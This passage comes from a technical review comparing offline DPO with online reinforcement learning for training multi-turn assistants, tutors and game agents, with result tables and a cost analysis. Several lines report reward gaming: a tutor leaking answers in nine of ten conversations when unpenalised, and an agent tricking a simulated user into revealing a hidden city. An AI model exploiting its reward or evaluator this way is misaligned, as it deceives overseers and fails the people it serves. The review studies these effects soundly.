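| None, with a prompt to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62.0 | 33.7 | 46.0 |
| Supervised training | 35.2 | 11.7% | 13.5% | 68.0 | 42.0 | 58.0 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% | 78.0 | 40.7 | 52.0 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3% | 15.5% | 82.0 | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 |

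PPO scores highest on documents and coding, but on mathematics it scores below offline DPO and slightly below the supervised model it started from. Online DPO is best on mathematics and second on the other two tasks.

Online DPO's lead over offline DPO in task success is small, at 0.4 BLEU, 0.7 points on coding and 1.0 point on mathematics. The mathematics test has 200 problems, so a lead of 1.0 point amounts to two problems. Online DPO also had an extra stage of training. Its lead in interactivity is much clearer, at 10.0 points on documents, 5.3 on coding and 10.0 on mathematics.

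The reward helps explain why interactivity improved most. A perfect interactivity score adds as much to the reward as a correct program does. On documents, the trained models' BLEU scores differ by only about 3 points out of 100, so a model has far more room to raise its reward by asking questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged interactivity in the final test and was instructed to give the top mark to an assistant that asks all the relevant questions. The online models therefore improved at something close to what they were trained to do, which isn't quite the same as becoming more useful.

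The paper's headline figure of 18.5% better task performance is online DPO's average relative gain over the untrained model prompted to ask questions, across the three tasks. Calculated the same way, its gain over offline DPO is about 4%. The study with 201 people compared CollabLLM only with untrained models, so it doesn't show whether online or offline DPO performs better.

These results offer limited support for the view that most of the benefit comes from fresh data. The offline pairs came from a different, much stronger model, yet switching to Llama's own responses barely changed task success. This may be because the offline pairs already ranked responses by their simulated continuations, so they contained more information about later turns than ordinary logs do.

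### Tutors and simulated patients

GRPO had a much larger lead over offline DPO in tutoring. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to help a simulated student with mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct played the student. A good tutor has to raise the student's success rate without giving the answer away, and the two goals conflict. The GRPO reward combines them:

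$$R = r_{\text{solve}} - \lambda\,(1 - r_{\text{accept}})$$

After the conversation, the student attempts the problem several times, and $r_{\text{solve}}$ is the share of correct answers. Language-model judges check whether the tutor leaked the solution and whether its guidance was helpful. $r_{\text{accept}}$ is 1 if every verdict is favourable and 0 otherwise. For example, if the student answers correctly 60% of the time and $\lambda$ is 0.75, the tutor's reward is 0.6 when the judges accept the conversation and −0.15 when they don't.

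The baseline is offline multi-turn DPO, trained on pairs of conversations, one that the judges accepted and one that they rejected. The table shows results on 500 new problems of the kind used in training. A judge from a different model family checked whether the tutor leaked the answer, and a separate reward model scored teaching quality.

| Tutor | Gain in student's success rate, in points | Conversations that leaked the answer | Teaching quality |
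|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| Supervised training | 8.9 | 36.0% | −0.3 |
| Offline multi-turn DPO | 16.4 | 35.6% | 0.2 |
| GRPO, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| GRPO, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| GRPO, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| GRPO, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| GRPO, judges' verdicts only | 7.6 | 3.4% | 3.9 |

GRPO beat DPO on all three measures when the penalty for giving away the answer was 0.5, 0.75 or 1.5. Without the penalty, the GRPO-trained model gave away the answer in nine out of ten conversations. The DPO-trained model gave away answers slightly more often than the untrained model, even though DPO's preference pairs came from judges who were checking for this.

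However, the GRPO reward included the student's success, while the DPO pairs reflected only the judges' verdicts. The GRPO run in the last row of the table is a closer comparison because its reward also left out the student's success. That model leaked far fewer answers than the DPO model but helped students less, with a gain of 7.6 points against 16.4. GRPO was clearly better at training a model to meet the judges' criteria, but its lead in student success may come more from the reward than from the training method.

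A third study, *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), trained the simulated user instead of the assistant. The goal was to keep language models in character as a patient, a student or a chat partner. A model playing a depressed patient, for example, often becomes cheerful after a few kind words from the therapist. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with PPO, and the reward was whether a judge model found each line consistent with the assigned persona.

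The offline method was Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single examples labelled good or bad rather than from pairs. PPO made the model more consistent than KTO or supervised training did in all three roles. Compared with the untrained model, PPO improved consistency by 58.5% for the chat partner, 20.6% for the student and 37.6% for the patient. These gains are relative to the untrained model's scores, which for the chat partner was 0.62 out of 1.

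This is evidence for online training over an offline preference method, but Abdulhai and colleagues did not test DPO. Their main test also used the measure that PPO had trained on. GRPO beat offline multi-turn DPO in Liu and colleagues' SOTOPIA runs. Together with the tutoring results, this suggests that online training often helps on familiar dialogue tasks, though CollabLLM shows that it does not always help much.

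### Games that were not in the training set

Better performance on familiar tasks may not carry over to new ones. In *PLAYPEN*, Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025) tested this with dialogue games such as Taboo, in which one player describes a word without using certain related words and the other guesses it. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on seven games, then tested it on new rounds of those games and on games it had not trained on. The number of unseen games is eight in the paper's text but seven in its results.

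The score for a set of games is the average share of games finished without breaking the rules, multiplied by the average quality of play in the finished ones. A model that finishes 60% of its games with an average quality of 50 scores 30.

Horst and colleagues began with supervised learning on about 7,000 examples of successful play by many models. They then trained two versions of the resulting checkpoint with offline DPO. The dialogue-level version learned from about 10,000 pairs of games, each with one success and one failure from the same starting position. The turn-level version learned from about 88,000 pairs of single messages, where both messages in a pair followed the same history.

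In GRPO training, the model played each of 686 starting positions eight times per pass through the data. GPT-4o-mini was its partner in the two-player games. One GRPO run started from the supervised checkpoint and another from the untrained model.

| Model | Training games, score | Unseen games, score | Unseen games, share finished | Unseen games, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 19.4 | 24.6 | 54.5% | 45.1 |
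| Supervised checkpoint | 40.1 | 22.5 | 50.6% | 44.6 |
| Supervised, then dialogue-level DPO | 32.3 | 19.5 | 51.7% | 37.7 |
| Supervised, then turn-level DPO | 33.3 | 21.0 | 48.3% | 43.4 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 24.3 | 31.8 | 67.3% | 47.3 |
| GRPO from the untrained model | 24.9 | 33.9 | 67.4% | 50.3 |

Starting from the same supervised checkpoint, dialogue-level DPO scored 8.0 points higher than GRPO on the training games but 12.3 points lower on unseen games. Both methods scored below the checkpoint on the training games, DPO by 7.8 points and GRPO by 15.8, so stopping after supervised training worked best for familiar games.

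### How single games produced the reversal

The reversal looks much less general in the appendices' results for each game. Most of GRPO's fall in quality of play on the training games comes from one game, Privateshared, in which the model plays someone like a travel agent's customer, who reveals details of a planned trip bit by bit. Between turns, the model must answer questions about which details it has already shared, and the quality score depends mainly on those answers.

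Horst and colleagues left these side questions out of the GRPO reward because the model's context omits its earlier answers to them, and so wouldn't show what a penalty was for. Quality in Privateshared fell from 97 after supervised training to 21 after GRPO, slightly below the untrained model's 23. DPO training did not include this game, and quality stayed at 93, so most of the gain from supervised training remained.

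GRPO also did badly in Imagegame, where one player describes a grid of letters and the other draws it. The share of finished games fell from 100% to 76%, and quality fell from 94 to 51. During GRPO training the model only drew the grid, with GPT-4o-mini giving the instructions, but in the test the trained model had to play both roles. The supervised and DPO data covered both roles in the two-player games, so GRPO had another disadvantage that had little to do with the algorithm.

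Matchit is the exception among the unseen games. In this game, two players each see a grid and talk to decide whether the grids are the same. After dialogue-level DPO, the model finished 27.5% of Matchit games, down from 97.5%, and quality fell from 69 to 18. The scores below leave out Privateshared and Matchit, and are approximate because the published results for single games do not add up exactly to the overall scores.

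| Set of games | Supervised checkpoint | Dialogue-level DPO | GRPO from the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven training games | 40.1 | 32.3 | 24.3 |
| Training games without Privateshared | about 32 | about 25 | about 25 |
| All seven unseen games | 22.5 | 19.5 | 31.8 |
| Unseen games without Matchit | about 17 | about 22 | about 28 |

Without these two games, DPO and GRPO tie on the training games, and GRPO's lead on the unseen games shrinks from 12.3 points to about 6. DPO also improves on the supervised checkpoint in the unseen games instead of falling behind it. The collapse in Matchit still matters when judging reliability, but the result fits a serious failure in one game better than a general inability to handle new ones.

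GRPO's gains on unseen games are also uneven. About half of its improvement over the checkpoint comes from a navigation game in which the model must produce a map in a strict data format at every step. The model finished 17% of these games at the checkpoint, 60% after DPO and 81% after GRPO.

### Overfitting and other explanations

Horst and colleagues suggest overfitting and likelihood displacement as reasons for DPO's poor results. The score fell even on new rounds of the training games, where it should have held steady or improved if the model had simply specialised in those games. Dialogue-level DPO also lowered Llama-3.1-70B's score on training games, from 53.6 to 36.9. Overfitting to particular transcripts could explain both falls, though it is harder to reconcile with the improvement in the map games.

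The mix of training pairs may partly explain why results differed between games. Taboo supplied 46% of the dialogue-level pairs, and its quality score rose by 7 points. The basic version of Wordle, a game of guessing a five-letter word, supplied less than 3%, and its share of finished games fell from 57% to 27%. The mix can't be the whole explanation, because turn-level DPO had nearly 14,000 Wordle pairs and its share of finished Wordle games was still 13 percentage points lower.

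In unfinished games, errors involving invented content or lost context made up a larger share of the DPO version's errors than of any other 8B model's. The researchers consider this a possible sign of overfitting, but a share can also rise just because other errors have become rarer.

Likelihood displacement is a weakness of the DPO loss itself. Log-ratio sums of −2 for the winning conversation and −5 for the losing one give the same loss as +2 and −1, because the loss depends only on the difference between them. In the first case, however, the winning conversation is only 0.14 times as probable as it was under the reference policy. The lost probability goes to other messages, which may be worse than either conversation in the pair.

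This could lower performance on both familiar and new games. But Horst and colleagues don't report how the probabilities of winning conversations changed, so it remains a hypothesis. A DPO run with an added imitation term, like the one in Agentic-DPO, would help test it, since that term pushes the probability of the winning messages back up.

A simpler explanation is that GRPO training gave the model more practice at finishing games. In all seven training games, the model received a reward of zero if it ended the game by breaking a rule or formatting a message badly. The DPO pairs included such failures only for the Wordle games. For the other games, they contrasted successful games with ones the model had finished but lost. GRPO's gains on unseen games came mostly from finishing more of them. Starting from the supervised checkpoint, it raised the share of finished games by 16.7 percentage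 points and the quality of play by only 2.7.

The source of the games is another possible cause. GRPO trained the model on its own games, while the DPO pairs came from an archive of games played by other models. An online DPO run from the same checkpoint could have separated the effect of the games' source from that of the loss, but the study did not include one.

### Teaching skills on a separate test

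The tutoring study gives some further evidence about new tasks from MathTutorBench, a separate benchmark that partly works by comparing a model's replies with those of human teachers. At giving students step-by-step support, the untrained model and the DPO model each beat the human teachers 37% of the time, while GRPO with $\lambda$ = 1.25 beat them 57% of the time. On a harder version of the task, GRPO won 61% of the time, compared with 47% for DPO and 45% for the untrained model.

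Other methods beat GRPO on some measures. Supervised training won 64% of the ordinary comparisons and was better at locating and correcting students' mistakes. GRPO also slightly lowered the model's own accuracy at solving problems, from 87% to 83%, while accuracy with DPO stayed at 86%.

The DPO model's scores on all nine tasks in the benchmark are within two percentage points of the untrained model's. What it learned may not have carried over to these tasks. DPO may also have changed the model very little, in which case a stronger DPO run could have done better or worse. The CollabLLM results don't resolve this, because Wu and colleagues tested their online DPO coding model, but not an offline one, on ambiguous questions from another dataset. The online model asked for clarification 53% of the time, up from 16% before training.

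### What happened to general knowledge

The DPO models in the dialogue games also did very badly on MMLU-Pro, a test of exam-style questions from many subjects. The supervised training stage before DPO caused most of the drop in their scores.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.4 | 40.4 | 76.9 |
| Supervised checkpoint | 13.2 | 46.8 | 67.3 |
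| Supervised, then dialogue-level DPO | 9.3 | 43.9 | 68.4 |
| Supervised, then turn-level DPO | 11.1 | 46.8 | 70.8 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 41.6 | 44.1 | 75.8 |
| GRPO from the untrained model | 43.7 | 39.3 | 77.0 |

Supervised training accounts for 30.2 of the 34.1 points that the dialogue-level DPO model lost on MMLU-Pro. DPO accounts for the other 3.9 points, but it slightly improved how well the model followed instructions. In the tutoring study, supervised training also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 86.8% to 79.5%, while the DPO model scored 87.0%.

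The supervised model may not have forgotten much, either. MMLU-Pro questions usually have ten options, so guessing gives a score of about 10. Another version of the supervised model scored only 1.7, probably because its answers were in a form that the test software could not read. The supervised models also improved on BIG-Bench Hard, which would be odd if they had lost most of their general ability.

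The recovery after GRPO is more puzzling. The MMLU-Pro score rose from 13.2 to 41.6, even though rewards for playing word games don't teach a model the answers to exam questions. Performance in Privateshared returned to about the untrained level. On most measures, the model trained with supervised learning and then GRPO resembles the one trained only with GRPO. GRPO seems to have undone much of the supervised training, both the useful and the harmful parts, but Horst and colleagues don't explain how 686 starting positions could have had so large an effect.

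This makes the comparison from a shared checkpoint harder to interpret than it appears. The GRPO run from the untrained model is clearer. It gained 5.5 points on the training games and 9.3 on the unseen ones, with almost no change in general knowledge or instruction following. However, there is no DPO run from that starting point to compare it with.

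## How much live interaction each method needs

Each pass of GRPO training in the dialogue-game study took 5,488 new games, while the DPO runs reused an archive of old ones. But the archived games had also taken time and money to play, and training uses other resources besides games. Papers often call a method "sample-efficient" without separating these resources, and a method that uses less of one may use more of another.

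### Five costs under one name

| Cost | What it counts | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations collected | Complete dialogues or attempts | An attempt with 40 turns counts the same as one with two |
| User or environment calls | Replies from a person, a simulator or a program | Candidate messages that nobody answers don't count |
| Tokens generated | All the text that the models write | Much of it may come from the simulator and the judge |
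| Accelerator hours | GPU time for generating and training | Includes time spent waiting for slow conversations |
| Human labels | Judgments of which conversation was better | Unit tests can replace them on some tasks but not on others |

ArCHer's claim of a hundredfold saving, for example, counts games and leaves out the computing needed to train its critics.

*OffSeeker*, the offline DPO study of agents that research questions on the web, lists its own search fees as zero. When the researchers tested online GRPO, they spent about $350 on searches over 50 training steps, which is about 350,000 searches at their price of $1 per 1,000. Each step took 20 to 30 minutes.

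The zero covers only fees during training. Before that, stronger models used the live web to produce the 33,000 trajectories for imitation. The 21,000 preference pairs required at least 21,000 more attempts, because each task supplied at most four pairs from its two best and two worst attempts. At 11.2 tool calls per attempt, the average for the dataset's questions, these 54,000 attempts would have needed about 600,000 calls. If half of those were searches, the fees would have been about $300, nearly as much as for the GRPO test. But anyone can now reuse the stored data for training without paying for more searches.

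Counting training steps can be just as misleading. *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026) compares its method, POPO, with an online method called DAPO on single-turn reasoning tasks. Both learn quickly per training step, but DAPO generates extra answers at each step. POPO typically needed only 30% as many generated answers as DAPO to reach comparable results.

With simulated users, judging a conversation can take longer than generating it. *EmoDistill* (2026) estimates the time for one training step on simulated negotiations. An offline step takes about 5 seconds. An online step would need 16 new negotiations, each taking about 75 seconds to generate and 180 seconds to judge (10 seconds for each of about 18 turns). With six negotiations running at once, the step would take 16 × (75 + 180) / 6 = 680 seconds, which the paper reports as roughly 130 times as long as an offline step.

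Judging takes 180 of the 255 seconds per negotiation, so a faster judge would save more time than a faster simulator. The researchers did not run the online version, and the ratio may overstate the gap because an online step's 16 negotiations would yield 288 judged turns. If an offline step uses only 16 judged turns, the online step would take about 8 times as long per turn.

*REVES* (2026) reports that three rounds of its method took about 30 hours on eight H200 GPUs, while online multi-turn training took over 48 hours on the same hardware. Online multi-turn training is slower because it has to generate conversations turn by turn for every update. *REVES* generates multi-turn attempts once per round, converts them into single-turn prompts, and runs online reinforcement learning on those prompts. It still trains on newly generated answers, but each one takes only a single turn.

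### What the AppWorld runs cost

One pass through the 72 training tasks in the LOOP study takes 432 attempts at LOOP's six per task, but only a third as many (144) at DMPO's two per task.

Instead of training in full passes, Chen and colleagues drew 40 tasks at random for each LOOP iteration and started 240 attempts. To avoid waiting for the slowest attempts, an iteration could stop once 90% had finished and every task had at least four finished attempts. The best run lasted about 90 iterations, so it used roughly 19,000 to 22,000 attempts, equivalent to 45 to 50 full passes. At the limit of 40 turns per attempt, that would be up to 864,000 calls to the environment. The true number is probably much lower, since three printed attempts from late in training took between 11 and 17 turns.

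The run took 42 hours on 16 H100 GPUs, or 672 GPU-hours. Half of the GPUs generated attempts and the other half trained the model. The total comes to about two GPU-minutes per attempt. The run required no human labels.

The other methods are harder to cost.

| Method | Known use of new attempts | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| LOOP | About 19,000 to 22,000 in the best run | The exact total after early stopping |
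| Expert iteration | 240 per iteration, as in LOOP | The number of iterations |
| PPO with a learned critic | 2,400 to prepare the critic, before policy training | The number of iterations after that |
| DMPO | Two per task | Tasks per iteration, number of iterations and running time |
| DPO with tree search | Up to 30 per search | The number of searches |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 1,613 successful attempts | The number of failed attempts |

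If DMPO also ran for 90 iterations of 40 tasks, it used 7,200 attempts. It would have needed about 270 iterations to match LOOP's total. LOOP's lead over DMPO could therefore come from making better use of the same number of attempts or from having three times as many.

The figure for rejection fine-tuning leaves out even more search time. The method ran 1,800 searches, one for each combination of 90 tasks and 20 randomness settings. The 187 searches that failed must have run to the eight-hour limit, which adds up to nearly 1,500 hours, although many searches could share the same hardware.

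### How often the data need refreshing

Data freshness is separate from the number of attempts. Lanchantin and colleagues tested several refresh intervals, starting each run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The math runs used problems whose answers software could check. The open-ended runs used 1,000 opening messages from real ChatGPT conversations, and a reward model scored the responses.

The first three results columns give accuracy on mathematics tests. In the last two, GPT-4 (for AlpacaEval) and GPT-4o (for Arena-Hard) judge responses to open-ended requests.

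| Method | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
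| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On mathematics, training worked as well when the model generating the responses was refreshed every 100 updates as when it was refreshed after every update. With 64 problems in each batch, that model could generate responses to 6,400 problems between refreshes. Offline DPO scored 5.0 points lower than online DPO on Math500 and 29.9 points lower on AlpacaEval.

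The open-ended runs needed less delay, because an interval of 100 updates was too unstable to use. On Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, the score was 43.0 with an interval of ten updates and 50.4 with an interval of one. The study's other open-ended measures differed by less than two points between those intervals, so the advantage of the shorter interval is uncertain.

Fresher responses probably don't explain the whole gap between offline and online DPO. On mathematics, the online and semi-online runs also updated the reference policy, while the offline run kept it fixed. The open-ended runs all kept it fixed, which makes that comparison cleaner. But they could last 1,500 updates, or 48 passes over the same 1,000 prompts. Online training generates new responses on each pass, while offline training repeats stored ones, so the online model also trained on more distinct responses.

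Refreshing less often saves waiting time because many responses can be generated in parallel while training continues, but the method still needs the same number of responses. Lanchantin and colleagues expect parallel generation to help most with large models, but do not report a measured speed-up. DPO also uses less memory per update, because it trains on two responses per prompt, whereas their main GRPO run trained on eight. Many generated answers still go unused. In each batch, roughly half of the mathematics problems produced no usable pair because the sampled answers were all right or all wrong.

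All of this evidence is single-turn, so the stored replies go out of date but the prompts do not. In a conversation, the histories go out of date too, which is the covariate shift that REFUEL tries to correct. If an updated policy would still choose the same kind of message 90% of the time at each turn, a single stored reply would be typical of it 90% of the time, but ten stored turns would be typical only about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). Users would also reply differently to the new messages, which would widen the mismatch.

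This is a reason to expect that long conversations need shorter refresh intervals, but none of the multi-turn studies varies the interval alone. The indirect evidence is mixed. REFUEL gained only 0.3 points from its second round of new conversations, and ArCHer learned more steadily with a larger store of old games. On AppWorld, Chen and colleagues found that expert iteration stayed stable when trained on stale attempts, while reinforcement learning often diverged on them. How stale the data can be therefore depends on the method's loss as well as the length of the conversation.

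### Training between deployments

A company with real users can't easily collect new conversations after every model update. It is more likely to deploy a model, record a batch of conversations, retrain the model on them and deploy it again. *Iterative Policy Optimization* calls this batch-online training and introduces a method for it, IterPO, which needs no user or simulator during the training stage.

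IterPO first trains a critic, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, that scores whole messages, as ArCHer's does. Instead of learning from its own later predictions, this critic learns from the results of the recorded conversations, discounted for delay:

$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Suppose the agent sells an item listed at $40 for $32, which earns a reward of 0.8. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the message that closes the deal has a target of 0.8, and the agent's message two turns earlier has a target of 0.9² × 0.8 = 0.648.

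Next, ordinary single-turn GRPO uses each recorded history as a prompt. The policy writes eight candidate replies to each, and the critic's scores serve as the rewards. Those scores already reflect later turns, so the multi-turn problem becomes a single-turn one.

The guarantee comes from a classical result on policy improvement. The new policy does at least as well as the old one over whole conversations if, after every possible history, its replies have at least as high an average value under the true $Q^\pi$ as the old policy's replies.

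A learned critic makes errors, and the paper extends the result to allow for them. Let $\epsilon$ be the critic's largest error and $\delta$ the largest shortfall in optimization. Without a penalty for drifting from the old policy, which is how the researchers ran IterPO, the bound becomes

$$V^{\pi'} - V^{\pi} \;\ge\; -\frac{\delta + 2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The right-hand side is never positive, so this version limits how far performance can fall but does not guarantee an improvement. With $\gamma = 0.9$, perfect optimization and a maximum error of only 0.05, it still allows a drop of 1.0, which is more than any method's average return in the main experiments. As with offline ArCHer, the critic is least reliable for replies unlike those in the logs, and the next round can expose its errors only after the model has given users the bad replies.

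The experiments cover six negotiation games, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct playing both sides. Each of four rounds supplied 400 conversations, for a total of 1,600. The table shows each method's average discounted return on new scenarios over three training runs, using the checkpoint that performed best on the training scenarios.

| Method | Craigslist sale | Ultimatum game | Deal or No Deal | CaSiNo | Job interview | Alliance |
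|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| PPO on recorded batches | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| KTO | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Offline ArCHer | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| GRPO on immediate reward only | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| IterPO | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

GRPO on immediate reward uses the same procedure as IterPO but does not account for future turns. IterPO scored 0.12 higher in Deal or No Deal and 0.10 higher in Alliance, but almost the same in the Craigslist sale and CaSiNo, so accounting for future turns helped in only some of the games. The Alliance result depended on choosing the right checkpoint, since IterPO's score after the final round was only 0.51.

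No baseline used DPO or held new conversations between updates. The results show that a few hundred conversations per round can improve a model, but not how much performance IterPO loses by avoiding live training.

IterPO needs fewer user replies by generating more text. If each recorded conversation contains four agent messages, a batch of 400 conversations gives 1,600 histories, and GRPO generates 12,800 candidate replies to them without any response from a user. A full run took between 3 and 27 hours on two A100 GPUs, depending on the game.

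### When a new conversation is worth its cost

A simple rule brings these costs together. Let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the expected improvement from collecting one more conversation and training on it, and $c_{\text{new}}$ the full cost of doing so. Let $g_{\text{old}}$ and $c_{\text{old}}$ be the improvement and cost of training once more on a stored conversation. A dollar buys an improvement of $g_{\text{new}}/c_{\text{new}}$ in the first case and $g_{\text{old}}/c_{\text{old}}$ in the second. While reuse still helps, live collection is the better use of the next dollar if

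$$\frac{g_{\text{new}}}{g_{\text{old}}} > \frac{c_{\text{new}}}{c_{\text{old}}}$$

If a new conversation costs ten times as much as reusing an old one, it is the better purchase only if it improves the model more than ten times as much. Each extra pass over the same data tends to help less, so the advantage of reuse shrinks during training. Once reuse stops helping, new conversations are worth collecting as long as the improvement justifies their cost. Money already spent on stored conversations doesn't count in this comparison, but a developer who has yet to collect them should include that cost.

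In a software environment such as AppWorld, a new attempt takes relatively little extra compute. LOOP split its GPUs equally between generation and training, so if both halves were equally busy, a new attempt took about twice as much GPU time as a reused one. Reuse also stopped helping fairly soon. For example, the best checkpoint from rejection fine-tuning came after 30 of 100 passes, and later passes overfitted the training tasks. LOOP benefited from several updates on each batch, but a second update on each batch made CANOPY much worse. The sensible number of reuses is therefore small and depends on the method, and after that, generating new attempts is worth the extra compute.

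Paid tools make online reinforcement learning more expensive, and the improvement it brings is uncertain. According to *OffSeeker*, online training raised the BrowseComp-ZH score of WebSailor-v2, a 30B research agent, from 28.3 to 44.1, but the score of another agent, DeepDive-9B, fell slightly after such training, from 15.7 to 15.1. *OffSeeker*'s own offline DPO stage added 2.4 points on the same benchmark.

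Online training often takes even longer relative to offline training when it uses a simulated user. In Chen and Yuille's τ-bench runs, a GRPO step took 8.5 times as long as an Agentic-DPO step, yet the two methods finished with about the same score on the 9B model. If they took a similar number of steps, the live conversations added a lot of training time without a clear gain in score. Live training may have been more worthwhile in the tutoring study, where GRPO did much better than offline DPO at avoiding leaked answers. If offline DPO could not have closed that gap with more passes over the stored pairs, even a much longer training time would not count against live training.

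The cost of a new conversation relative to a stored one is far higher when paid humans take part. Suppose a conversation takes 15 minutes at $20 an hour, and reusing a stored one costs a cent in computing. The new conversation costs $5, so it has to improve the model about 500 times as much to be worth the money. A run on LOOP's scale, with 20,000 attempts, would cost $100,000 in wages, while IterPO's 1,600 conversations would cost $8,000. It makes sense to use up the stored conversations first and then buy new ones in small batches. Methods that depend on a learned critic are also riskier with little data, as SWEET-RL's poor result on the smallest ColBench dataset suggests.

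Real customers cost less than paid participants because their conversations take place anyway. Recording the outcomes still costs money, and a worse model may do harm while it is being tested. Collecting a batch may take days or weeks. At two weeks per batch, four rounds would take about two months, even if they needed little computing.

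## Whether the results hold when the user changes

In most of the dialogue results so far, a language model plays the user in both training and testing. REFUEL's simulated user, for example, had instructions to ask the next question at every turn. A method that does better under those conditions could still do worse with real customers, who misread questions, lose patience and leave.

In the studies that change the user, results depend heavily on which user the model was trained with. In the most careful of these studies, online training with the most common kind of simulator had no measurable benefit with real people. But none of them compares DPO with reinforcement learning, so they don't show which method works better with a new user.

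### How simulator shift hurts each method

The expected reward depends on the user as well as the policy:

$$J(\pi, u) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim (\pi, u)}\,[R(\tau)]$$

Here $\tau$ is a conversation between policy $\pi$ and user $u$. Online training raises $J$ for the simulator, but developers want a high $J$ for the people who will use the model.

Suppose a model solves the tribe task from ColBench 30% of the time if it answers at once, 45% after one question and 60% after four. The simulator answers every question, so online training pushes the model towards asking four. If each question makes 20% of the remaining users give up when the users are real people, only about 41% would stay for all four ($0.8^4$), and the success rate would be 0.41 × 60%, or about 25%. That is lower than the success rate from answering at once (30%) or asking one question (0.8 × 45% = 36%).

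More online training would not fix this, because every new conversation comes from the same patient simulator. The model can also learn to exploit faults in a simulator, as ArCHer's agent did when it tricked the simulated user into naming the hidden city.

Offline training can't search for such faults, but it still depends on the users in its logs. Preference pairs from conversations with the patient simulator would also favour asking four questions, since conversations with four questions succeed more often. Logs of real people would include some who left early, but they were reacting to an older assistant, so the logs can't show how many people would stay to answer the new model's questions.

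The multi-turn DPO loss may also be more biased with people than with simulated users, because people's replies vary more. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes role-playing language models as predictable, unlike people, who rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated.

### CollabLLM with 201 people

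Wu and colleagues recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each person chose a topic, made some notes and then exchanged at least eight messages with one of three assistants: the untrained Llama model, the same model prompted to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Participants rated the interaction from 1 to 10 every three turns and rated the finished document at the end.

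Documents written with CollabLLM scored 8.50 on average. Of the people who used it, 56.9% rated the document very good, compared with 39.3% for the untrained model, and 63.8% found the assistant highly engaging, compared with 42.6%. They also finished 10.4% faster than people using the untrained model and 15.6% faster than people using the prompted one. One person complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Some CollabLLM users also complained, including one who had to repeat information.

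The percentages are consistent with groups of 58 people for CollabLLM and 61 for the untrained model. With groups that small, the 17.6-point gap in the share of very good documents is only about twice its standard error. The evidence for the 21.2-point gap in engagement is a little stronger. The two assistants are nearly tied in the share of documents that are at least good, at 91.4% for CollabLLM and 88.5% for the untrained model.

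The study suggests that training with a simulated user can produce an assistant that real people prefer. It can't show whether offline or online training works better, because it included only one trained model, and Wu and colleagues do not say which of their four variants it was.

### Four simulators and 283 people

Suh and colleagues trained one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, against four simulated users. Every run used GRPO with the same reward, the average score from two language-model judges.

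All four simulators came from the same 14B model. The plain role-player got a summary of the user's goal and a prompt taken from CollabLLM. A second version began with a real person's opening message, and a third also had a random persona, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. The fourth also began with real opening messages, but the researchers fine-tuned it on the users' messages in about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats between people and OpenAI's models.

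In the human study, 283 people did writing tasks with two assistants side by side for at least five turns. At each turn they picked the better response, and the conversation continued from there. Suh and colleagues also used WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the model writes only the last reply and other language models check it against a list of requirements. The table gives the win rate of the first assistant in each pair.

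| Pair of assistants | People | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the plain role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 55.4% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against untrained | 58.1% | 68.4% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against trained with the plain role-player | 57.3% | 63.9% |

The human evaluation figures have a margin of error of about 4 points. Evaluators found no improvement from training with the plain role-player. On WildBench, the three pairs came out in the same order as in the human evaluation, but the fine-tuned user's advantage was about twice as large.

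Part of that advantage probably came from the real opening messages, which the plain role-player lacked. On WildBench, giving the role-player these messages raised the trained assistant's win rate against the untrained one from 55.4% to 59.9%, and adding personas raised it to 61.3%. The win rate was still about 7 points higher with the fine-tuned user.

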